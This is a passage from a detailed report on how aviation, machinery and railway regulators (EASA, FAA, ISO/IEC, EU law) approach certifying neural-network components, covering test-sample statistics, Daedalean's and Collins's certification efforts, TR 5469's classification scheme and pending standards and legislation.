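where N is the number of training examples and d measures complexity. Roughly, d is the largest number of examples that this type of model could fit under every possible labelling. A model with a higher d can more easily memorise its training data, so good results on those data mean less.

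This bound is nearly useless for large networks. If d is one million and the team has one million images, the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledged that such bounds were often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of data was unreasonably large, though it hoped for better bounds.

The alternative is to test a finished model on new data, which makes its complexity irrelevant. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples needed. If the team fixes the model before testing it on n independent samples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

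δ = 2e^(−2nε²), so n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To know the error rate to within 0.01, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the team needs

n = ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 72,500

A network that gets 2% of these samples wrong therefore has a true error rate between 1% and 3%, except in that one-in-a-million case. The same result applies to the callout network, which has 97 adjustable numbers, and to an image network with millions.

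Fixing the model before testing stops the team from picking a version that scored well by luck, as a maker of retrained medical devices might. The calculation can still allow for a limited choice of models. If the team commits in advance to comparing 20 models, it replaces 2/δ with 40/δ and needs about 87,500 samples. It cannot make this correction if it keeps creating new models in response to the test results. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test data, but only under careful control.

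#### Why aviation needs more

An error rate known to within 0.01 is far too imprecise for a critical aircraft system. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, would require about 725 million samples under Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality overestimates the number needed when errors are rare. A network that made no mistakes on about 138,000 samples could support a claim that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

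EASA points out that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 images is still too high for a hazardous failure, which must occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. If the camera took ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the network would misread an average of 3.6 images an hour. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one in any given hour would be about 97%.

If every misread image counted as a hazardous failure, the network could misread only about one image in 360 billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take more than a trillion images without an error, or 30 million hours of flying.

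The landing aid does not need such a perfect network, because the software that tracks the runway can ignore an isolated mistake. Suppose the aid shows a false position only after the network misreads five images in a row. If each image had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being misread, the chance of misreading any particular five would be 1 in 10²⁰.

But successive video frames are not independent. Five frames span only half a second and show almost the same scene, so low sun that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next four. The true chance of five errors in a row may be much closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 10²⁰.

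This also undermines the original test. A camera taking ten frames a second records 72,500 frames in about two hours, but those frames might show only a few runways in one kind of weather. In the worst case, each approach to a runway counts as little more than one independent sample, and the team would need tens of thousands of approaches, at different airports and in different conditions, to justify the same claim.

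The bound also applies only to the average error. A network that errs on 1% of images overall could be wrong about every snow-covered runway if snow appears in 1% of the data. Measuring each box of operating conditions separately helps, but the team then needs enough test images in every box.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence in a system requires developers to understand its internal design thoroughly as well as test it. The W-shaped process adds evidence about data and training, but that evidence does not show how the network reaches its answers. EASA acknowledged that the process might leave a complex model too opaque. For critical functions, it expected developers to also need backups, several different components or runtime monitors.

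### Daedalean's interest in the rules

Daedalean had a commercial interest in the process it was helping EASA to write. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported that the company was working with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne to sell landing guidance and traffic detection for existing light aircraft and helicopters. The two joint studies covered these systems. After the second report, Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Aviation Today that the company had enough "to file a real application for a real system".

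Daedalean also had considerable control over the reports. Seven of its employees wrote the second one with six EASA officials, and the company kept the copyright. The public could read only 104 of the first report's 135 pages. An appendix to the second, about the difficulties of using graphics processors, stayed confidential until January 2024, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). Other companies with the same hardware problem had to wait more than two years to read it.

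EASA used findings from both projects in its first guidance. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote the guidance, had also worked on the second report. Daedalean lists EASA's use of its concept as a milestone on its "roadmap toward the certified product". A company in this position could steer a regulator towards evidence that it already has and its competitors lack.

EASA arguably needed help from people who had built such systems. Cima and colleagues write that the project let the guidance draw on the experience of "actual AI/ML product developers". They had an obvious reason to think so, but Redman and colleagues had independently found little research on the subject. Regulators who had never trained a network would have struggled to judge which requirements were practical. The FAA also studied Daedalean's landing system, and FAA staff were aboard test flights in Florida in March 2021, according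 to Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network-based runway landing guidance* (2022).

Using one company for both projects was still a risk, and a second partner with a different product would have reduced it. However, the guidance does not look especially favourable to Daedalean. It calls for large, independent test sets, which are expensive for a start-up. Daedalean planned to upgrade its landing system to Level B by 2024 so that it could land an aircraft in an emergency, but EASA expected to restrict learned components at that level. The public could comment on the draft for ten weeks, and the guidance covers other organisations' uses, such as predicting aircraft trajectories and corrosion.

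### The first guidance

EASA published the draft in April 2021 and the finished guidance that December. Applicants could use the guidance to see what EASA was likely to ask for, and EASA could refer to it when agreeing requirements for a particular project. It was not a regulation or an accepted means of compliance.

The guidance covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It applies only to systems that assist people, which EASA calls Level 1. EASA's AI levels describe how much the machine does and are separate from assurance levels.

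| AI level | What the system does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Provides or analyses information | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to check |
| 2 | Decides or acts while a person oversees everything | Decides whether to continue an automatic landing, which the pilot can overrule |
| 3A | Decides or acts, and a person steps in when safety requires it | Flies a drone in a fleet that one operator supervises |
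| 3B | Decides or acts with no possibility of override | None given |

EASA began with guidance for AI that assists people, partly because most companies also planned to introduce assistance first. It extended the guidance to Level 2 in a later edition.

A low AI level does not necessarily mean a low risk. The landing aid is at Level 1A, the lowest AI level, but EASA judged that it could contribute to a hazardous failure, which normally calls for assurance Level B. EASA expected to limit the use of learned components at assurance Levels A and B until it had more experience. This limit could have applied to the landing aid, EASA's main airborne example, although Daedalean intended to certify the first version at Level C.

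Restricting a system to assistance relies on a person noticing when it is wrong, which is hardest when the system is most useful. EASA's Level 1B example is a system that listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency. A pilot who heard the controller clearly can easily reject a wrong suggestion. But EASA expected the system to help when the audio was poor, and a pilot who couldn't make out the frequency has little to check the suggestion against unless they ask the controller to repeat it.

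## 2022 to 2026: first aviation approvals and the limits placed on them

EASA's 2021 guidance described the evidence companies should prepare, but no company had yet taken a learned component through certification. The best-documented attempt since then is American and involves a small neural network that gives pilots advice on cruising altitude, which they are free to ignore. The FAA agreed on how Collins Aerospace could show that the network met the rules, but this was not approval of a finished product. As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced approval of a cockpit product built around a neural network.

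### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function

An airliner's most efficient altitude depends on its weight, the wind and the temperature, and usually rises as it burns fuel. Avionics can calculate this altitude, but the conventional algorithm needs a lot of computing. Collins replaced it with a compact neural network in a function called Recommended Cruise Level, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. (Cofer works for Collins, and the other two work for helicopter manufacturers.)

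Collins did not need a neural network to choose the best flight level. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, an engineer at the company, told an industry panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) had sorted possible uses of machine learning in aviation by their complexity and the harm a failure could do. Choosing the best flight level was among the lowest on both measures.

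The function was rated Level D because it posed little risk. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the pilot can reject it, and following it would most likely just burn extra fuel. Cofer describes software at this level as a "black box", because developers test it against its requirements without examining the code in detail. It therefore hardly mattered that a network's weights can't be traced to requirements or that code coverage is meaningless for a network, the two problems that had done the most to keep neural networks out of aircraft.

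Cofer thought the simplicity of such a network might also let engineers show that it had no unintended behaviour. If it had four inputs and engineers divided the range of each into 100 steps, there would be 100 million combinations, which a computer could test in under three hours at 10,000 a second. The original algorithm could supply the right answer for each one, much as the ACAS X table did for the collision-avoidance networks. The engineers would still need to show that the network's output did not change sharply between the steps, but they could calculate a limit on how fast it can change. They could not do any of this for a network that reads camera images.

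### What the FAA agreed to

When a project raises a new certification question, the FAA can write an issue paper, which records the problem and how the agency and the applicant resolve it. Collins began by submitting a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how the team collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network, including its tools and settings
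- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

Ford said that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. The result was an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which sets out a means of compliance for this network and applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders.

Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax the assurance level. It also examined the training data and network design, which have no counterpart in a conventional Level D program. These extra checks seem modest, given that the network replaces readable code. But Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the network's size or error rate, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

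They conclude that the project showed that machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". That is a fair inference for small advisory functions, but agreeing on a method is an early step. A manufacturer must still apply the method to a particular product, obtain the FAA's authorisation for that product, and get separate approval to install it in an aircraft. Neither Collins nor the FAA appears to have announced those later steps.

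By a looser definition, the FAA had accepted machine learning years earlier. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning". But the ACAS X table did not come from training examples, so nobody had to ask whether a set of training examples was complete. Collins's case is new because it raised that question.

### Daedalean's traffic detector

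Daedalean's traffic detector is a harder test. It uses a camera on the aircraft to detect hazards that do not broadcast their position, such as birds, parachutes and gliders, and alerts the pilot. The company is seeking Level C certification for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). Daedalean says in AIN's *AI and Sensors Set Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) that both regulators have been willing to treat the helicopter application as a test case for machine learning.

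Like PAPNET, the detector supplements a search that a person already makes. If it misses a glider, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless the pilot has started to look out of the window less.

Certification has taken much longer than planned. The timeline in Daedalean's *Robust & Safe* shows an application in December 2021 and certification in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gives a later expected date of early 2025. In August 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri that he was aiming for the end of that year (*Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, 2025).

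By then, Daedalean had passed two of the four audits that regulators normally carry out on airborne software. The third was due to start that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the American pilots' association AOPA. The audits usually cover planning, development, verification and the finished product, in that order, so the company had not yet passed the one on verification, where a neural network differs most from ordinary code. Later in 2025, AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

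In January 2026, the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) says the team will keep working on civil aviation as well as defence. Gouverneur had already told Scerri that Daedalean was very active in military markets that do not require certification, so Destinus may have less reason to seek certification quickly.

Other companies had applied in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was handling several applications case by case and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. EASA does not appear to have announced any approvals since.

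Missed dates are weak evidence that the requirements are too strict, because start-ups often miss dates for other reasons. But they mean that nobody has yet publicly taken a vision network through the whole process, so it is still unclear how much evidence a regulator will require.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published its roadmap in 2024, more than four years after EASA's first. The Air Current reports that the agency released it quietly at a specialists' meeting in July. An advisory committee had asked for one in 2022, and the FAA agreed that uncertainty about which methods it would accept was discouraging companies. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, acknowledges in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) that EASA's earlier work helped to shape the roadmap.

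The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI is a frozen model, which engineers can assess once before it enters service. Learning AI keeps changing in use, so nobody can assess each version in advance. The FAA would have to assess the learning process itself and might need new rules, such as repeated certification. The agency regards this as a subject for research. NASA had faced the same problem with the learning networks on its F-15.

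The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. Its more detailed guidance on software and hardware has a gap, because it relies on engineers being able to trace requirements down to the design. Conventional failure analysis also starts with a list of the ways a component could fail, which engineers may be unable to produce for a neural network. The FAA's roadmap suggests extensive stress tests of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft.

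Developers can still update a frozen model, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The roadmap has no equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby told the same panel as Ford that updating models safely was "the next big question".

The FAA wants to gain experience where failures do the least harm, starting with minor functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. In its roadmap, it suggests that Level D may be enough for a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. The same failure in an airliner would call for Level A. A company could therefore try a network in a drone's flight controls long before it could propose one for an airliner.

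The roadmap also tells developers to treat AI as a tool and not to describe it as a person. One reason is that responsibility stays with the designer. Another is that pilots might expect a system described as a copilot to make the kinds of mistakes that people make.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

In March 2024, EASA (2024) published the second edition of its general guidance, which added Level 2 systems, those that make decisions automatically under human oversight. It calls for one kind of explanation for the engineers and auditors who examine the model and another for the pilots or controllers who use it. Applicants must also plan to record data in service, so that they can monitor the system and investigators can reconstruct an accident. Applicants who move the model to different hardware must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat.

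In November 2025, prompted by the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed its first rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual parts of aviation. Until both are final, applicants must agree special conditions with EASA for each project.

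A draft third edition of the guidance followed in June 2026, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also explores Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be somewhere else or "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026).

EASA has also become more explicit about the limits of human supervision. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". People need training, suitable alerts and a realistic way to take over. This is a better standard than requiring only that a pilot be present, as the two fatal car crashes in Florida and Tempe show.

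### How the two authorities differ

| | EASA | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of work | General objectives first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general guidance |
| How it handles early projects | Special conditions and certification review items | Issue papers |
| Main distinction | How much the system does without a person | Whether the model still learns in service |
| Ethics | Part of the assessment | Outside the roadmap, except where it affects safety |
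| Starting limits | Nothing at Levels A or B | Minor functions first, more critical ones with experience |

EASA writes its requirements first, so a company can see most of them before it spends money on a product. Officials may, however, write requirements that nobody has tried to meet. The FAA avoids this risk by working from real products, but other companies learn less from an agreement reached in one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that both authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that applicants know what to expect.

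In practice, the two approaches overlap. EASA deals with its first applicants individually, and the FAA says it will use industry standards once they are ready. The FAA's approach has produced an agreed method sooner, but for a much easier product than Daedalean's, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better.

A company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could make learned components uneconomic. They work for manufacturers and so have an interest in a single process, but regulators share the aim. Pham says the FAA wants the two authorities to accept each other's design approvals, and both have been following Daedalean's application side by side.

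### The dispute over ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE's joint committee is writing ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to align the two authorities by giving them a shared standard, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. It follows EASA's W-shaped process and defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers assess the models and data processing together, then use existing standards for the software and hardware that run them.

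The committee had expected to finish in 2022. An SAE ballot on a draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). A European consultation followed that August, and the committee set a new target of June 2026, which it also missed. In October 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described the standard as a draft, and the target had reportedly moved to 31 December.

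The delay matters most to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its new rules. The FAA objects to the draft's content, which, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it thinks puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that flies. The FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the finished system. The examples below are invented for a cruise-altitude network.

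| Characteristic | What the applicant might have to show |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | The network closely matches the correct altitudes in its development data |
| Behaviour | It gives suitable advice within its intended conditions, and its response to an impossible aircraft weight is known |
| Expected error | On new flights, its advice wastes less than a stated amount of fuel on average |
| Level of confidence | The applicant can put a figure on how reliable the network's calculation is |
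| Sensitivity | A one-degree change in temperature does not shift the advice by several thousand feet |
| Data completeness | The data cover every valid combination of inputs, including a heavy aircraft in hot air |

The FAA usually relies largely on evidence about the development process when it approves software, but for neural networks it wants more evidence about the product itself, as Kurd and Kelly did in 2003.

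The committee presented its case at an FAA meeting in August 2025, though it did not call the presentation a reply. It argued that the draft already takes a "performance-based approach", because developers must set requirements for performance and data at the system level and show that the model meets them. It described a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also said that the draft requires less of developers when a failure would do less harm, and that it leaves existing standards unchanged.

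The two sides differ less than they seem to. An expected error measured on the finished model is informative only if the test data represent real flights, and a reviewer can judge that only by knowing how the team collected the data. The FAA's own list includes data completeness. A team that follows a good process still needs to measure how the finished model performs.

The FAA's approach works best for a network like Collins's, where engineers can measure nearly everything that matters. For a camera system, nobody can test every scene, so the assessor must rely more on how the team chose its data. Product evidence also becomes less conclusive as the permitted failure rate falls. The committee goes too far in describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds", because a network can have a good average score and still fail every time under certain conditions.

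### What remains excluded

The first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only Levels C and D, so developers cannot use it for a component that a hazard analysis puts at Level A or B. It will also be limited to frozen models trained by supervised learning, and will leave human factors and information security for later work.

| Excluded | Reason | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels A and B | Little operating experience and no accepted way to assure such models | EASA does not accept them, and the committee has not agreed on guidance |
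| Models that learn in service | Nobody can assess each new version before it flies | The FAA treats them as research |
| Reinforcement learning | More complex and less well understood than supervised learning | In EASA's 2026 draft, and planned for the standard's second edition |
| Systems that act without close human oversight | EASA wanted to prove the basics first | In EASA's 2026 draft |

AIA, the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, argues that AI should not face stricter safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. Excluding neural networks from Levels A and B seems to break this principle, since conventional programs can reach Level A. But developers may need different evidence to meet the same requirement. They can support a conventional Level A program with traceability and coverage, and have to find other evidence to replace both for a neural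 network.

Operating experience will not fill that gap quickly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year with a Level C network, would log 500,000 hours a year. By the 3/n rule, a year without a failure would support a claim of at most about six failures per million hours. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million hours, and demonstrating that would take 60 failure-free years at the same pace. Experience at lower levels can help improve the methods and show regulators what goes wrong, but justifying the move to Level B will require other evidence.

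Cofer proposed using complexity as one criterion for deciding which networks could perform critical functions. He thought a network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, could qualify even at Level A if its developer used formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense tests, but that vision networks could not qualify yet. This approach is more precise than excluding every network from critical functions, and the work on collision avoidance suggests that it is feasible for some networks.

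The same work also supports caution. Cofer described a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. The analysis caught this serious fault only because the engineers had thought to check that situation.

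Christensen and colleagues find that researchers have shown that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected uses, including a network that reads runway signs. They consider standard verification insufficient above that level.

The FAA is already funding research at DAL A, the strictest level. In July 2026 it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE researchers. The study uses the Overarching Properties, under which a developer must show that a product's specification captures what people need, that the product meets the specification, and that anything extra it does is harmless. These properties suit the FAA's preference for judging the finished product. For a vision network, the third is the hardest to show because nobody can list everything extra the network has learned to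 do.

EASA's move towards advanced automation will have limited effect on airliners while learned components are not allowed at Levels A and B. A system that flies passengers without a pilot would perform many functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so it could not use learned components for them. Advanced automation is more likely to start with small drones, where an authority can allow a lower assurance level for the same function.

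## 2022 to 2026: machinery and railways

Industrial safety committees began by working out which uses of AI the existing standards could already cover, a more modest task than writing a new standard for learned components, as aviation's committees had set out to do.

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports that people took the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main industrial standard, as advising against AI in safety-related systems, even for diagnostics. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two researchers from the German accident insurers' safety institute complained that the standard had "no usable information" on the subject, and added that the committee revising it had no plans to include any.

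ISO and IEC had already formed a group to fill the gap. It worked with members of the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508 (Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022). ISO and IEC published the group's technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*, in January 2024. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig still expected certification bodies to ask for such documents.

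### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

The report, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), grades AI on two scales. One is the technology class, which depends on how far known methods can assure the AI:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra methods to cover the rest.
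- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

A component can contain elements from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. But a trained model can be Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify its parameters.

The other scale is the usage level, which depends on how the AI could affect a safety function. The examples below are invented and describe a warehouse robot.

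| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Detects a person and stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Checks whether a safety camera's lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, but can determine what the safety function decides | Generates the rule for when to stop |
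| B2 | Used only in development, with no such influence | Suggests tests for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Slows the robot near people, so a separate safety stop acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Reads shelf labels on a separate computer |

At every level from A1 to C, developers can use existing methods for Class I technology, but must add suitable requirements for Class II. The committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III at these levels. At Level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes, because engineers only have to show that the AI cannot interfere with the safety function. A model may keep learning in use only at Level D.

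This is a considerable change from a table that rated one AI technique by SIL alone, but TR 5469 does not specify which SIL a Class II component can reach.

### A robot that stops for people

One of the report's examples is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever appears in each part of each image. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor.

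Only the distance estimate is learned, but the decision to stop depends on it, so the committee put the network at Level A1. It assigned the network to Class II after listing the properties the network needed and finding methods to examine each. To show that the network is verifiable, for example, developers must define a correct output, measure errors in single images and in sequences, and decide in advance how much testing is enough. They must also ask what happens if the warehouse differs from the places where they collected the training images.

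Finding suitable methods does not show that a particular robot is safe. As with EASA's guidance, a developer and an assessor would still have to agree on the number of images and the maximum error rate.

Those numbers could be demanding. Suppose the stop must meet SIL 2, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a person steps into the robot's path ten times an hour. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the network must miss fewer than one person in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss.

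The report also describes ways to judge whether the data cover enough conditions, mostly taken from an outside source. One is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of conditions must appear together at least once. For example, ten distances, six types of clothing, five light levels, four postures and three floor surfaces make 3,600 combinations, but pairwise coverage might need little more than 60. However, the data could then include crouching people in dim light and crouching people in dark clothes, but nobody crouching in dark clothes in dim light. For more serious risks, developers can require every set of three conditions to appear, which takes at least 300 combinations in this example.

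#### Adding a conventional safety function

Suppose the robot also has a laser scanner, with conventional software, that stops it whenever something comes within two metres. The scanner meets SIL 2 without the network. The network slows the robot when it detects a person further away, which puts the network at Level C.

The network could now miss one person in 100 and the robot would still be at least as safe as one with only a scanner, provided the network cannot override the stop or make the robot go faster than the scanner allows for. The network would still need the extra evidence for Class II, and its developers would have to freeze it, but they would not have to show that it misses only one person in 10 million.

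Many safety scanners sweep a single horizontal plane near the floor, so they may miss a person leaning into the robot's path from a platform. Cameras are most useful for hazards that the scanner misses, but if the developers rely on them to prevent such an accident, the network is back at Level A1 for that hazard.

When developers have no conventional function to fall back on, they can use several networks. Suppose a robot stops if either of its two networks detects a person, and each network misses one person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each network's misses came from conditions in which both fail, the pair would miss about one person in 10,000. TR 5469 therefore suggests making the networks different, for example by using separate teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor. This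 should reduce shared errors, but developers would still have to measure how many remain.

### Problems with the scheme

The German researchers criticised both scales while the report was still a draft. They pointed out in KAN's article that the usage levels don't depend on how dangerous the whole machine is. A network that stops a small cleaning robot and one that stops a large press could both be at Level A1. This problem is smaller than it seems, because developers still have to work out the SIL separately, and the SIL depends on the danger.

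Their objection to the classes is harder to answer. A technology's class depends on whether safety standards can deal with it, but the report exists because the standards did not deal with AI. The class therefore records an assessor's conclusion without giving much help in reaching it. The researchers thought properties of the technology itself, such as its complexity and transparency, would be a better basis for the classes. On the other hand, a class defined by available methods can change as the methods improve, so a network that was in Class III in 2024 could move to Class II without being modified.

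The usage levels are also open to interpretation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to make operators more aware of the danger. Because a separate system with conventional logic handles emergency shutdown, the designers put the AI at Level D and noted that this would allow them to update the model while it is in use.

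Level C seems at least as plausible. Operators who see a forecast might stop a leak earlier, or might wait because it looks reassuring. Either response would change how often the shutdown system has to act, and TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as an example of Level C. At that level, the model could not keep learning in use. Designers have an incentive to choose the more lenient level, so an assessor should check that choice as carefully as the model.

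Klüver and colleagues describe a prototype mine-hoist monitor that also keeps a learned component beside conventional equipment. Two control systems read the safety-critical signals and compare them, and a neural network that has learned the pattern of fault-free operation adds a further check. Klüver and colleagues argue that AI could make such systems safer, because two identical channels can share a design mistake that a different type of software might catch. This is a good reason to add a network, as long as its false alarms do not lead operators to ignore it.

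### From a report to requirements

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three subjects as the report: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, explains that the specification's first part sets requirements that developers must use together with existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

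The third edition of IEC 61508 depends on this specification. In a draft of the first part, IEC applies the standard to Class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to Class II software, but does not extend it to Class III. The draft scope of the software part is less clear, because IEC mentions all three classes without explaining how their treatment differs.

National committees voted on a draft of the first part between February and May 2025, and IEC closed a later round of voting on 13 November 2026. The final text of the software part had reached the approval stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. If TS 22440 is not ready by then, the new edition will refer developers of Class II components to unfinished requirements.

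Even after publication, buyers will need to read certificates carefully. The draft allows assessors to apply SILs to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. A processor could therefore have a SIL 3 certificate for its hardware while running a network that nobody knows how to assure. The certificate would be evidence that the processor calculates correctly, but not that the network recognises people.

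Myklebust and colleagues reported in 2024 that leadership of the committees had moved from consultants to large companies, with convenors from Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA for IEC 61508 and from NVIDIA for TR 5469. Such companies know the technology well and can pay for years of committee work. They would also profit from standards that let customers use their products in safety systems.

### The railway standard

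The European railway standard EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on board trains. Its entry on AI now names machine learning, so a developer can no longer argue that it does not cover a frozen network for spotting obstacles on the track, but the clearer wording does not make such a network easier to approve.

EN 50716 also gives developers more freedom to work in repeated cycles instead of completing each stage before starting the next. This suits machine learning, where teams often return to their data after a poor test result. But developers must still supply evidence for each stage, and faster cycles do not help them trace a requirement to a particular weight in the model.

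### What European law requires

EU product laws set broad safety requirements and leave most technical details to standards. If the EU formally recognises a standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Myklebust and colleagues show the intended route for AI, from TR 5469 through TS 22440 to a European standard that the EU could recognise. Committees have no fixed deadline for agreeing on a standard, but the laws apply from fixed dates, and manufacturers then have to comply even if no standard is ready.

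The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, even when sold separately. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer follows a recognised standard.

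It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers frozen models. On a broad reading, it covers any safety component whose behaviour came from training, so the warehouse robot's network would need outside assessment. On a narrow reading, it covers only components that keep changing in use, and the manufacturer might be able to assess a frozen network itself. But TR 5469 allows learning in use only at Level D, where the AI is not part of a safety function. The narrow reading would therefore have the odd result of requiring outside assessment mainly for components that the report gives developers no way to assure, while exempting those they could realistically build.

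The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and area of movement, and that people be able to correct it at all times. The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions that must remain available for a year. An investigator could use these records to find out whether the warehouse robot failed to detect a person or detected the person but failed to stop.

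The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added a second set of requirements. It classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including machinery law, and those laws required outside assessment of the product. A component that was not considered "self-evolving" might therefore not be subject to either outside assessment under machinery law or the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

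The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The Act's high-risk requirements have never applied directly to railways, cars or aircraft, but the EU has to take the requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

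### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The version adopted in 2026 exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements and gave the Commission until August 2028 to transfer the safeguards into machinery law. This puts machinery in much the same position as cars and trains.

The case for simplification is that the two laws overlapped. The warehouse robot's manufacturer would have had to satisfy both, with two sets of definitions and possibly two sets of standards, for one network performing one function. Small manufacturers would have found this hardest. A mismatch between the laws could also have made a product less safe, if engineers spent time reconciling documents instead of testing.

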